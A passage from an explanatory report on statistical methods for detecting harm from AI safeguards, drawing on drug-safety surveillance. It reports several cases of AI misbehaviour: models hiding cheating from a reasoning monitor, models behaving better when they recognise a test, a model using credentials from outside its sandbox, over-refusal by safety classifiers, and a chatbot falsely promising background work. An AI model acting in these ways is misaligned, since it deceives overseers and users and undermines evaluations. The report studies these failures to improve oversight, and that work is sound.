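| All bad outcomes | 2 | 4 |

Counting bad outcomes only after disclosures can hide harm that a full count would reveal. A developer might reasonably choose the narrower count because the safeguard acts after disclosures. After a week, that count is 7, a third below the expected 10.5. The likelihood ratio for a doubling is then $2^7 e^{-10.5}$, or 0.0035, which lowers a 1% prior for harm to about 1 in 28,000. The full count from the same week raises the same prior to 69%. Collecting more data on outcomes after disclosures would only make the developer more certain, wrongly, that the safeguard is harmless.

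The solution is to count outcomes among everyone the safeguard could have affected, whether or not it acted on them. Clinical trials do this when they analyze every patient as part of the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who stopped taking the drug.

Training can also make a measure unreliable. Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the monitor found less such reasoning, but the model continued to cheat. The monitor's count had been a fair measure of cheating until the developers trained against it. A team that penalises, even by accident, what a monitor detects therefore needs another measure that is not used in training, preferably one based on the model's actions.

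Monitors of this kind may be getting less reliable for other reasons. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor raises fewer alarms on a newer model, the model may be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing more.

### When models recognise a test

Developers judge many safeguards by a model's score on safety tests before release. That score is a surrogate for behaviour in real use, and it fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of scenarios when its reasoning treats them as real, but in only 1% when its reasoning treats them as tests. Before safety training, it treats 20% of the test scenarios as tests, and afterwards 80%. The measured rates are

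$$0.2 \times 1\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 8.2\%$$
$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

The score improves by two-thirds. In real use, where few situations look like tests, the rate stays near 10%.

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI reasoning models to consult written principles against covert actions, such as hiding information that a user needs. They then tested the models in scenarios unlike those in the training. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models' reasoning also included more statements that the scenario might be a test. To separate the two effects, the researchers altered the reasoning and measured covert actions again. As *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises the result, explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and removing it can increase them. At least part of the reduction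 therefore depended on the scenarios looking like tests, so the benefit in real use is probably smaller than the test results suggest.

Editing a model's text can remove only the test recognition that the model states there. Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model), quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the measure of stated test recognition. Further analysis suggested, however, that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reasonable use for such statements, which is to compare how often they occur in tests and in real use. A much higher rate in tests suggests that the tests are unrealistic, though the report acknowledges that a low rate proves nothing.

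Measures of test recognition also disagree. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways to measure it on open models and found that the results were barely correlated. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore measures separately whether a model mentions a test unprompted and whether it can identify tests when asked. A developer who reports a single "awareness" figure should state which measure it used.

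Later results suggest that the problem has grown, though they don't repeat the experiment of altering the reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in 3.1% of test scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any recent Claude model before it, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests. Recognition probably doesn't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% while voicing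 less suspicion.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found a similar pattern. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes were unsafe when the model mentioned a possible test in its reasoning and 39% when it did not, and two other open models differed in the same direction. This is only a correlation, since the scenarios that look most like tests may also be those with the most obvious danger. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of mentioning a test on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a test, then carried out the hazardous instruction.

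More realistic tests are the most promising remedy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It classed 98.9–100% of the transcripts from OpenAI's traditional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Their alternative to these tests takes a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures of test recognition, these replays scored within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations.

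The replays also predicted real behaviour better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. For types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But across all types, the replays' estimates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They estimated one kind of cheating at 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues also warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replays.

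The method has a more basic limitation for the distress safeguard, because no distressed person reads the message the chatbot produces in a replay. A replay can show how often the chatbot would end a conversation, but not whether the user would then hide their distress, leave or come to harm.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request. Almost any safeguard that blocks or refuses can cause it, and developers can measure it directly before release by sending the model harmless requests on sensitive topics. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, while the over-refusal rate went from 0.05% (±0.07 points) to 0.08% (±0.09 points). Safety seems to have improved, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a doubling of over-refusal. By the formula in the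 previous section, a developer with a 1% prior would need about 100,000 harmless requests to be 95% sure of a rise from 0.05% to 0.08%.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe two kinds of error, refusing harmless requests (over-refusal) and responding badly to harmful ones, and when one falls the other often rises. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was among the recent models with the lowest over-refusal and also had high rates of harmless responses.

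Tests of the model alone miss refusals caused by separate classifiers. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers block some harmless uses out of caution. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks that paddo says had nothing to do with cyberattacks. The safeguards may also open a route to harm, because another model answers the requests they block. By paddo's account, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that replacement model.

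Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks probably added little protection. A count of blocks can't establish this because it includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so someone has to judge a sample of blocks individually.

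An average refusal rate can hide harm to a small group of users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become more conservative and cover more topics for users flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose a developer flags 1% of users, some of them wrongly, and refuses 5% of flagged users' harmless requests but only 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, even though the rate for flagged users is 100 times the rate for others. Developers should therefore report over-refusal separately for any group that a safeguard treats differently.

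A low over-refusal rate also doesn't mean that the replies are good. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had very low rates, but Anthropic found that some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. Changes to the system prompt largely fixed this. In the invented example, a grader could easily count a helpline message as a correct safe response and record zero over-refusal. At the outset, the safeguard cuts off 200 conversations a day, of which only 1.5 would have led to a serious bad outcome without it. For the rest, more than 99% of the people cut off, the main effect may be that their conversation ended.

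### Ranking the measures

Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. If each measure has a 4.8% false-alarm rate, like the weekly rule in the first section, and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22% with five measures and 63% with 20. People soon learn to ignore a dashboard that gives false alarms this often. Surveys also cost money, and questions about distress can intrude on the people they are meant to protect.

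The developer could keep the total near 5% by giving each of five measures a false-alarm rate of 1%. For serious outcomes after one week, this raises the bar from 21 to 24 and lowers the power against a doubling from 93% to 80%. Waiting until day 10, with a bar of 32, raises the power to 91%, but the safeguard causes six more bad outcomes in those three days. An unequal split works better. Setting the one-week bar for serious outcomes at 22 gives a false-alarm rate of 2.9% and keeps the power at 89%, which leaves about 2% for the other measures to share.

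That requires ranking the measures and keeping only those for which a bad result would change what the developer does. The outcome that matters comes first, followed by measures that the safeguard can't easily distort, ordered by how quickly they give a result, including the time it takes the data to arrive. Suppose 36 of the 120 users who still disclose distress each day would normally stay away for the following week, and the safeguard raises that number by a fifth. With a 1% prior, the developer needs about 400 expected events to be 95% sure, which takes 11 days of conversations plus a week of waiting, or 18 days in all. This estimate is rough because the users who still disclose may differ from those who stopped. Counting serious outcomes takes only 10 days in the example, where the graders learn of each outcome at once. If reports took two months to arrive, it would take 70 days, and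 the share of users staying away would become the main early warning.

| Rank | Measure | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious bad outcomes among all users | An alarm |
| 2 | Distress in a survey of randomly chosen users | An alarm, at a higher bar |
| 3 | Users who stay away for a week | A closer look at ranks 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Conversations ended when the user was in no danger | A narrower trigger for the message |
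| 5 | Where users went next | No action alone; it helps to explain the others |

The developer should set this order before release, along with the weight given to earlier evidence. The dashboard can still include helpline delivery, but only to show that the software works.

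## Searching for harms nobody predicted

The measures in the previous section all came from a written list, which can include only harms that somebody thought of. Drug regulators can't foresee every reaction either, so they also collect reports of anything bad that happens to people taking a drug, and search health records for patterns that nobody specified in advance. Some AI developers now search conversations in a similar way. Harm from the distress safeguard in the invented example is hard for all these methods to detect, because the people it harms most may no longer be using the chatbot.

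### Comparing reports of harm

The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of suspected drug reactions. Manufacturers must send in reports, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the agency can watch for risks this way without specifying them in advance.

Many of the reports describe coincidences, since people taking a drug also fall ill for other reasons. Analysts therefore use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of all other reports. Suppose a similar database existed for AI products, and 12 of its 200 reports about the distress safeguard listed the same harm.

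| | Name the harm | Do not name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about the safeguard | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other reports | 300 | 19,700 | 20,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

$$\frac{12/200}{300/20{,}000} = \frac{6\%}{1.5\%} = 4.0$$

A computer can calculate the ratio for every combination of product and event in the database and list the highest ratios for people to investigate, so this harm could be found without anyone suspecting it first.

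Small counts produce the most extreme ratios. If the safeguard had only 10 reports and one of them mentioned the harm, the ratio would be 6.7, higher than before. Yet chance alone would produce at least one such report about 14% of the time. A list sorted by the raw ratio would put many of these chance results at the top.

Bate and colleagues introduced a measure in 1998, the *information component*, that deals with this by shrinkage, which means pulling unreliable estimates towards "no difference". It starts from the number of reports that would name the harm if the safeguard were no different from the rest of the database. The safeguard accounts for 200 of the 20,200 reports, and 312 reports name the harm, so the expected number is $200 \times 312 / 20{,}200$, or 3.09. In the version used in *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a group of diabetes drugs, the analyst adds a half to both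 the observed and the expected number and takes the logarithm to base 2:

$$\text{IC} = \log_2\frac{12 + 0.5}{3.09 + 0.5} = 1.80$$

Each unit is a doubling, so 1.80 means about 3.5 times as many reports as expected. The added halves work like a weak prior centred on no difference. They hardly change a large count, but they pull a small one down a long way. The same study also gives a formula for the lower end of the 95% interval, where $n$ is the observed number:

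$$\text{IC} - \frac{3.3}{(n+0.5)^{1/2}} - \frac{2}{(n+0.5)^{3/2}}$$

| | 12 of 200 reports | 1 of 10 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Expected number | 3.09 | 0.15 |
| Information component | 1.80 | 1.21 |
| Lower limit | 0.82 | −2.6 |

Analysts usually treat a lower limit above zero as a signal, so the 12 reports qualify and the single report does not. Rules based on the raw ratio are more prone to false signals. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* requires a ratio of at least 3 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far a table departs from chance. The single report passes with a score of 4.9 under the plain chi-square formula, but fails with 0.8 after a standard correction for small counts. The study counts a signal as high-confidence only if four different methods agree.

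One of the four is based on a different form of shrinkage that DuMouchel published in 1999. His method fits a distribution to the ratios of all the product–event pairs in the database and uses it to estimate how much to shrink each ratio. If nearly all the ratios are close to 1, the method sharply lowers an isolated high ratio.

Significance tests can't replace shrinkage, because they do not by themselves separate the size of a deviation from the amount of data behind it (Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, 2011, *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*). With millions of reports, a ratio of 1.1 can be highly statistically significant and still not be worth investigating.

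### What a count of reports leaves out

A reporting ratio doesn't include the number of people who used the product, so the 200 reports could come from ten thousand users or ten million. The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. If the developer fixed a bug that had caused 100 of the other 188 reports, the harm would make up 12 of the remaining 100, and the ratio would rise from 4.0 to 8.0 without any additional harm.

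Most harms also go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. If the same were true of the distress safeguard, the 4 bad outcomes a day would produce about one report every four days. A developer who initially put the chance of a doubling at 1%, and who knew how many people used the chatbot and how few of them reported harm, would need about 162 days to become 95% sure of it. If every bad outcome were reported, they would need 10 days.

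That calculation assumes that the reported share stays at 6%. If the safeguard also makes people less willing to contact the company, and the share falls to 3%, then 4 harmful outcomes a day produce as many reports as 2 did before, and collecting reports for longer won't reveal the increase.

Publicity can have the opposite effect. Suppose a newspaper story about the safeguard led three times as many people to report this harm. The database would then hold 36 such reports out of 224, and the ratio would jump from 4.0 to 10.7, again with no change in the harm.

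Public databases of AI incidents are more prone to publicity bias than drug databases, because they collect news stories. The AI Incident Database has gathered more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) warns that it over-represents cases that attract attention or fit current debates. Some harms never appear as single incidents. Hoffmann's example is the effect of AI companions on human relationships. If a safeguard left distressed people slightly worse off, that harm would probably not appear as a single incident either.

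Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to correct for growing use. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown. The framework classes the trend as "Mitigating" if exposure grew and harm per exposure fell, and as "Escalating" if both grew. The analyst abstains if the evidence is too weak.

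Their main case concerns how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. News-based counts were a poor guide. One database, run by the OECD, had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. They therefore estimated the frequency from company figures and web traffic.

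| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm grew more slowly than use, so the framework classifies the trend as mitigating. Mengesha and colleagues allow for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, and give mitigating a weight of 58.6%, unclassifiable 31.6%, and escalating 9.8%.

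Anyone interpreting a rising incident count should separate an increase in harm from an increase in use, as the researchers do here, but their result is less certain than it looks in the table. The fall in harm per exposure comes almost entirely from OpenAI's ratings of its own models' replies, which the researchers extended to every chatbot. They also measure harm by a surrogate, bad replies, so if every chatbot adopted the distress safeguard, the framework would probably show an improvement even if bad outcomes doubled. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't identify new ways in which harm arises. Researchers can use it only to answer questions that someone has already thought to ask.

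### Scanning thousands of outcomes with TreeScan

Health records avoid some of these problems because hospitals record a diagnosis whether or not anybody suspects a drug. But the records contain thousands of diagnoses, and testing 60,000 outcomes separately at the usual 5% level would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

The statistician Martin Kulldorff and his colleagues developed the tree-based scan statistic, or TreeScan, to search for harms nobody had predicted. It began in 2003 as a way to monitor deaths from occupational disease, and researchers first used it for drug safety in 2013, according to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). That review found 44 studies up to May 2025, and vaccine safety was the most common application.

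TreeScan arranges diagnoses in a tree, with related ones close together. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives the example of paralytic ileus, a paralysis of the bowel, which is a single leaf on the large branch of digestive diseases. TreeScan tests both leaves and branches, so it can detect a rise in one rare diagnosis or a small rise spread over many related ones.

The version most common in vaccine studies also searches over time. It looks only at vaccinated people and asks whether the cases of a diagnosis bunch together in some period after the injection. Each person serves as their own comparison, which removes lasting differences between people who do and don't get vaccinated. For each branch and each period, the software compares the number of cases observed, $n$, with the number expected if cases fell evenly over the follow-up, $E$. The score is roughly

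$$n\ln\frac{n}{E} - (n - E)$$

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the first section, with the best-fitting rate ratio, $n/E$, in place of 2.

To correct for the number of tests, the software moves the cases to random days, repeats the whole search and records the highest score anywhere in the tree. It does this thousands of times. A cluster in the real data counts as significant only if its score beats nearly all of these random maximums. Each random dataset has as many chances as the real data to produce a high score by luck, so the correction works without counting the tests or measuring how much they overlap.

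*Tree-based data mining for safety assessment of first COVID-19 booster doses* (Yih, Daley and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health organisations covering more than 12 million people. The network was already checking 23 chosen outcomes every week. The scan added almost every other diagnosis that brought people to a hospital or emergency department within 56 days of a booster. It checked each diagnosis in every period of 2 to 28 days within those 56 days, which makes more than 1,100 periods per diagnosis.

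There were 519 cases of urticaria, or hives, after 1,873,849 Moderna boosters. About 46 would have fallen on days 11 to 15 if the cases had been spread evenly, but 283 did. The rough formula gives a score of 275, close to the 270.7 (p = 0.0001) that Yih and colleagues report. The excess was about 14 cases per 100,000 doses.

The scan showed that a search with no hypothesis can find a real reaction and when it starts, although doctors had already described this delayed rash. Most evidence for such methods also comes from known reactions. *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms*, for instance, scored TreeScan and two other algorithms on whether they recovered reactions already on the product labels. Unknown harms may be harder to find, since people tend to notice the conspicuous ones first.

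Searching so widely also made each harm harder to detect in the same study. After the Pfizer booster, 8 of 20 cases of acute myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, fell on days 3 and 4. Regulators had linked myocarditis to these vaccines in 2021. Someone who had chosen that diagnosis and those two days in advance would have calculated a probability of about 2 in 10 million that a cluster that size would arise by chance. After correction for the whole search, the p-value was 0.0163, too high to meet the study's cut-off of 0.01.

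A wide search would also make harm from the distress safeguard harder to detect. Searching 1,000 independent outcomes while keeping the total false-alarm rate at 5% would raise the number of serious outcomes needed to trigger an alarm in one week from 21 to 32. The chance of detecting a doubling would fall from 93% to 25%, and the developer would need about 19 days of data to bring it back to 90%. The developer should therefore run a wide search alongside the short list of chosen measures and give it its own share of the allowed false-alarm rate.

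Some clusters that pass the correction are still misleading. In *Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023), Yih and colleagues searched more than 60,000 possible events and found that COVID-19 itself clustered in the first ten days after the boosters. The vaccine had not caused these cases, but it began to protect people after about ten days, so there were fewer cases later and the early ones looked like a cluster. Influenza and cough clustered towards the end of follow-up, probably because winter infections were spreading by then. Yih and colleagues also warn that the method can miss harms that do not cluster in time or within the tree.

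An AI developer could run such a scan on its own logs, using a tree of conversation topics and user actions instead of diagnoses. Unlike a patient who stops taking a drug but stays in the hospital's records, a user who leaves a chatbot stops appearing in the developer's logs, so the scan would find the harm in the example only if the tree included absence as an outcome. A developer who had chosen to watch the share of distressed users who stay away for a week would need 18 days to be 95% sure that it had risen. If that share were instead one of 1,000 outcomes in the scan, each with a thousandth of the prior, the developer would need about 28 days but would not have to guess which outcome to watch.

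Linking chatbot use to health records would be far more informative, because the records would include the people who left. It would need users' consent, which the most distressed users might be the least likely to give.

### Reading conversations at scale

Conversations contain much more detail than diagnosis codes, and models can now read them in large numbers. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses models this way to find failures that nobody had listed in advance. The method relies on people reacting when a model has served them badly, even if they don't realise what went wrong.

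Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. For each conversation with such signs, a model judges whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change, and quotes its evidence. This model isn't told which failures to look for. Models then group the suspected causes into themes.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's written rules for its models. A worsening mood is useful for deciding where to look, but it is weak evidence of a breach. If 2% of ordinary conversations contained a breach, 4% of the flagged ones would, and users in the other 96% would have become upset for some other reason. Identifying harm therefore depends mostly on the second step, in which a model looks for a cause.

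Some of the failures would have been hard to list in advance. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and kept a user waiting for hours. In another, it ended message after message by asking permission to continue, which had become irritating by the eighth time. The system found a possible romance scam by luck. A user had asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, and the system flagged the conversation because the message sounded distressed.

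As a check, the judging models compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone, and found differences that users and OpenAI had already described, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. In a separate test, GPT-5 matched human experts' labels better than the older o3, which did better than o1. Both checks support the claim that the method can find problems without a list, but they used failures that people had already recognised, so they can't measure how many problems it misses.

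It would probably miss the distress safeguard, because the user has no next message in which to react. Sheahan describes a case in which ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows of a user's data, and the mistake became visible only because the user came back to complain.

A developer could extend the method by having the model also read each user's next conversation. This would help detect harm to users who return hurt or angry, but not to those who never return or who return and no longer mention their distress. In the example, 3 of the 4 daily bad outcomes follow conversations in which the user disclosed nothing, so those conversations contain little evidence for the model to judge.

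Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, looks for patterns across conversations. A model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and another model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. To protect privacy, staff see only groups that cover enough different users. Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though each conversation looked harmless on its own.

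The minimum group size makes rare harms hard to find, because four bad outcomes among 20,000 conversations would be too few to form their own group. Clio could still detect disclosures of distress falling from 200 a day to 120, a drop far too large to be chance even on a single day. But a team that believes in its safeguard might well present the drop as a success.

Anthropic's later work with Clio has a similar limitation. In 2025 the company studied conversations in which people sought emotional support and found that users' language tended to become slightly more positive by the end. It cautioned that it could not tell whether the improvement lasted.

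### Adverse event reports about AI

None of these searches of conversations can include someone who has left, but doctors, relatives or coroners may know what happened to that person and could report it if they had somewhere to do so. Gailmard and colleagues propose such a reporting system for AI, based on a survey of 11 existing ones, most of them American, in medicine, transport and digital security.

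They recommend starting with a short list of severe events that developers must report, and accepting voluntary reports of everything else from users and companies that build on the models. A broad mandatory list would swamp the agency with trivial reports and make the serious ones harder to find. People and companies that report also need legal protection, since they have a reason to stay silent if they expect punishment. The US aviation system keeps reports confidential and shields pilots who report their own mistakes from some penalties. Reports should also go to outside researchers. A partnership of academics studying medicines, including cancer drugs and anticoagulants, identified dangerous reactions faster than the regulator did alone.

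Voluntary reports matter more than mandatory ones for finding harms nobody predicted, because a mandatory list covers only harms that someone thought to include. Gailmard and colleagues concede two limits of reporting that bear directly on the distress safeguard. Reports are little help in estimating the size of a risk unless someone also knows how many people used the system. And people can report an event only if they recognise that it is worth reporting.

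The second limit is more serious here. A doctor who treats a patient after self-harm has no reason to connect it with a chatbot that ended a conversation the night before, and the developer doesn't know about the injury. Suppose 6% of the 28 weekly outcomes lead to a report, and one reporter in ten happens to mention the chatbot. Reports that mention it would then arrive about once every six weeks, and collecting 12 of them, as in the first table of this section, would take about 16 months.

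A better form could shorten that wait considerably. It could ask, for every case of self-harm, whether the person had recently used a chatbot and how the last conversation ended. The reporter would then not need a theory about the cause. If everyone who reported could answer, the 12 reports would arrive in about seven weeks. Some would describe people who would have come to harm anyway, so the developer would still have to compare users with and without the safeguard. But the developer would know to look at how conversations ended, and which safeguard to test.

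## Building a comparison and working out how much data it needs

To find out whether the distress safeguard does harm, the developer has to estimate how many bad outcomes would have happened without it. In the invented example, that number is 2 a day by assumption. A real developer must get it from a comparison, and there are four main designs to choose from.

A *before-and-after comparison* contrasts the weeks after release with the weeks before. In a *staged rollout*, the developer gives the safeguard to a growing share of users, perhaps 10% in the first week and everyone by the fourth. A *holdback* is a randomly chosen share of users who don't get the safeguard during the comparison. A *retrospective comparison* uses existing data, such as records of users who still had an older version of the app, or results from finished trials.

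| Design | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Anything else that changed at the same time looks like an effect | Large, sudden harms |
| Staged rollout | Small early stages contain few serious outcomes | Common failures |
| Randomised holdback | Some users go without the safeguard | Rare or slow harms |
| Retrospective | The two groups may differ in other ways | A quick first check |

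A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if the background rate stays constant. The developer's rule raises an alarm at 21 bad outcomes in a week, when 14 are expected. If a distressing news story raised the background rate by 20%, the false-alarm rate would rise from 4.8% to 18%. If the background rate fell by 30% over a holiday, the rule's power to detect a doubling would drop from 93% to 41%. The developer can watch for such shifts by tracking a negative control outcome, which is one the safeguard can't affect.

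A staged rollout limits how many people a bad safeguard reaches, but its early stages are too small to reveal rare harm. If 10% of conversations get the safeguard for a week, the developer should expect 1.4 events if it has no effect and 2.8 if it doubles the rate. An alarm set at 4 events would go off 5.4% of the time when the safeguard has no effect, and would catch a doubling only 31% of the time. The early stages can reveal common faults, since a fault that spoiled one conversation in 20 would affect about 100 conversations on the first day. If the developer picks the early users at random, those still waiting serve as a holdback. If the early users are volunteers, the comparison has the same problem as the sleep studies, where families who followed advice had lower risks to begin with.

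Replaying old conversations with a new model, as Williams and colleagues did, is also a retrospective comparison. OpenAI used the kinds of conversation people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. The estimate, like other tests of a model alone, leaves out the rest of the company's safety system.

### Rofecoxib and the choice of comparison

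Older anti-inflammatory painkillers can cause ulcers and bleeding, which by one estimate killed 16,500 Americans a year in the 1990s. Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was meant to give the same pain relief with less damage to the stomach, so it was in effect a safeguard. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the VIGOR trial, which randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or to naproxen, an older painkiller. Over a median of nine months, patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 serious stomach events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 for those on naproxen. But 0.4% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

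The paper presented this difference as a reduction in heart attacks among patients on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2. This was plausible, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot and rofecoxib does not. Since no group took a placebo, the trial could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or rofecoxib had caused them. The investigators had recorded heart problems for a later meta-analysis but had not planned to analyze them separately in this trial. Merck, the manufacturer, responded by letting patients in its other rofecoxib trials take low-dose aspirin.

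The counts were also incomplete. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) disclosed in *Expression of Concern* that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib. At least two of its authors had known of them four and a half months before publication. Including these, there were 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, over almost equal periods of treatment. For rofecoxib to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks.

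Other studies could show whether naproxen was that protective. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled observational studies of naproxen and found a 14% reduction in risk (relative risk 0.86). If naproxen had that effect and rofecoxib had none, a split of 20 to 4 or worse would happen about once in 400 trials. The paper also pooled the randomised trials of rofecoxib against any comparison drug or placebo. By the end of 2000, the trials gave a relative risk of heart attack of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33), with little evidence that the figure depended on what the control group took.

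The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after another large trial was stopped early because of heart problems. According to Medical Xpress (2009), the company's chief executive told a US Senate committee that until that trial, the combined randomised data had shown no difference between rofecoxib and placebo. Joseph Ross and colleagues tested this claim in 2009 by pooling the company's 30 placebo-controlled trials, with 20,152 patients, in the order the data became available. They counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and similar clotting events.

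| Data available by | Rate ratio, rofecoxib against placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The risk reached the usual threshold of statistical significance in June 2001 in this analysis, more than three years before the withdrawal. Merck called the methods flawed and the conclusions incorrect. MDedge reports that all the authors were or had been consultants for people suing the company, and that they obtained the data through that litigation. But the 2004 analysis, which relied on published trials and regulators' files, had already put the date slightly earlier.

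The two analyses also show that restricting the comparison to placebo removes the argument about naproxen but discards data. In December 2000, the results from the placebo trials alone were still consistent with no difference. An AI developer that compares a new safeguard only with its previous one faces the same ambiguity as in VIGOR. If bad outcomes are twice as common with the new safeguard, the new one may be doing harm or the old one may have worked well. Comparing both with a group that has neither safeguard would settle the question.

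### How many conversations a doubling takes

Suppose the developer wants a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, using a two-sided test at the 5% level (one that can declare either benefit or harm). If the baseline rate is known exactly, the number of conversations needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0} + 1.28\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is 0.0001 and $p_1$ is 0.0002. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 1.28 from the 90% power. The answer is about 142,000 conversations, or a week's worth.

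With a control group, chance affects both counts, so the comparison needs more data. For two equal groups, the number in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2\,(p_0 + p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

which gives about 315,000. On average the control group would then have 32 bad outcomes and the treated group 63.

Many developers would rather withhold the safeguard from only a few users. Let $k$ be the number of conversations with the safeguard for each conversation without it. Replacing $p_1$ with $p_1/k$ in the sum $p_0 + p_1$ gives the number of conversations needed without the safeguard.

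| Share held back | Conversations held back | Conversations treated | Days needed | Extra bad outcomes meanwhile |
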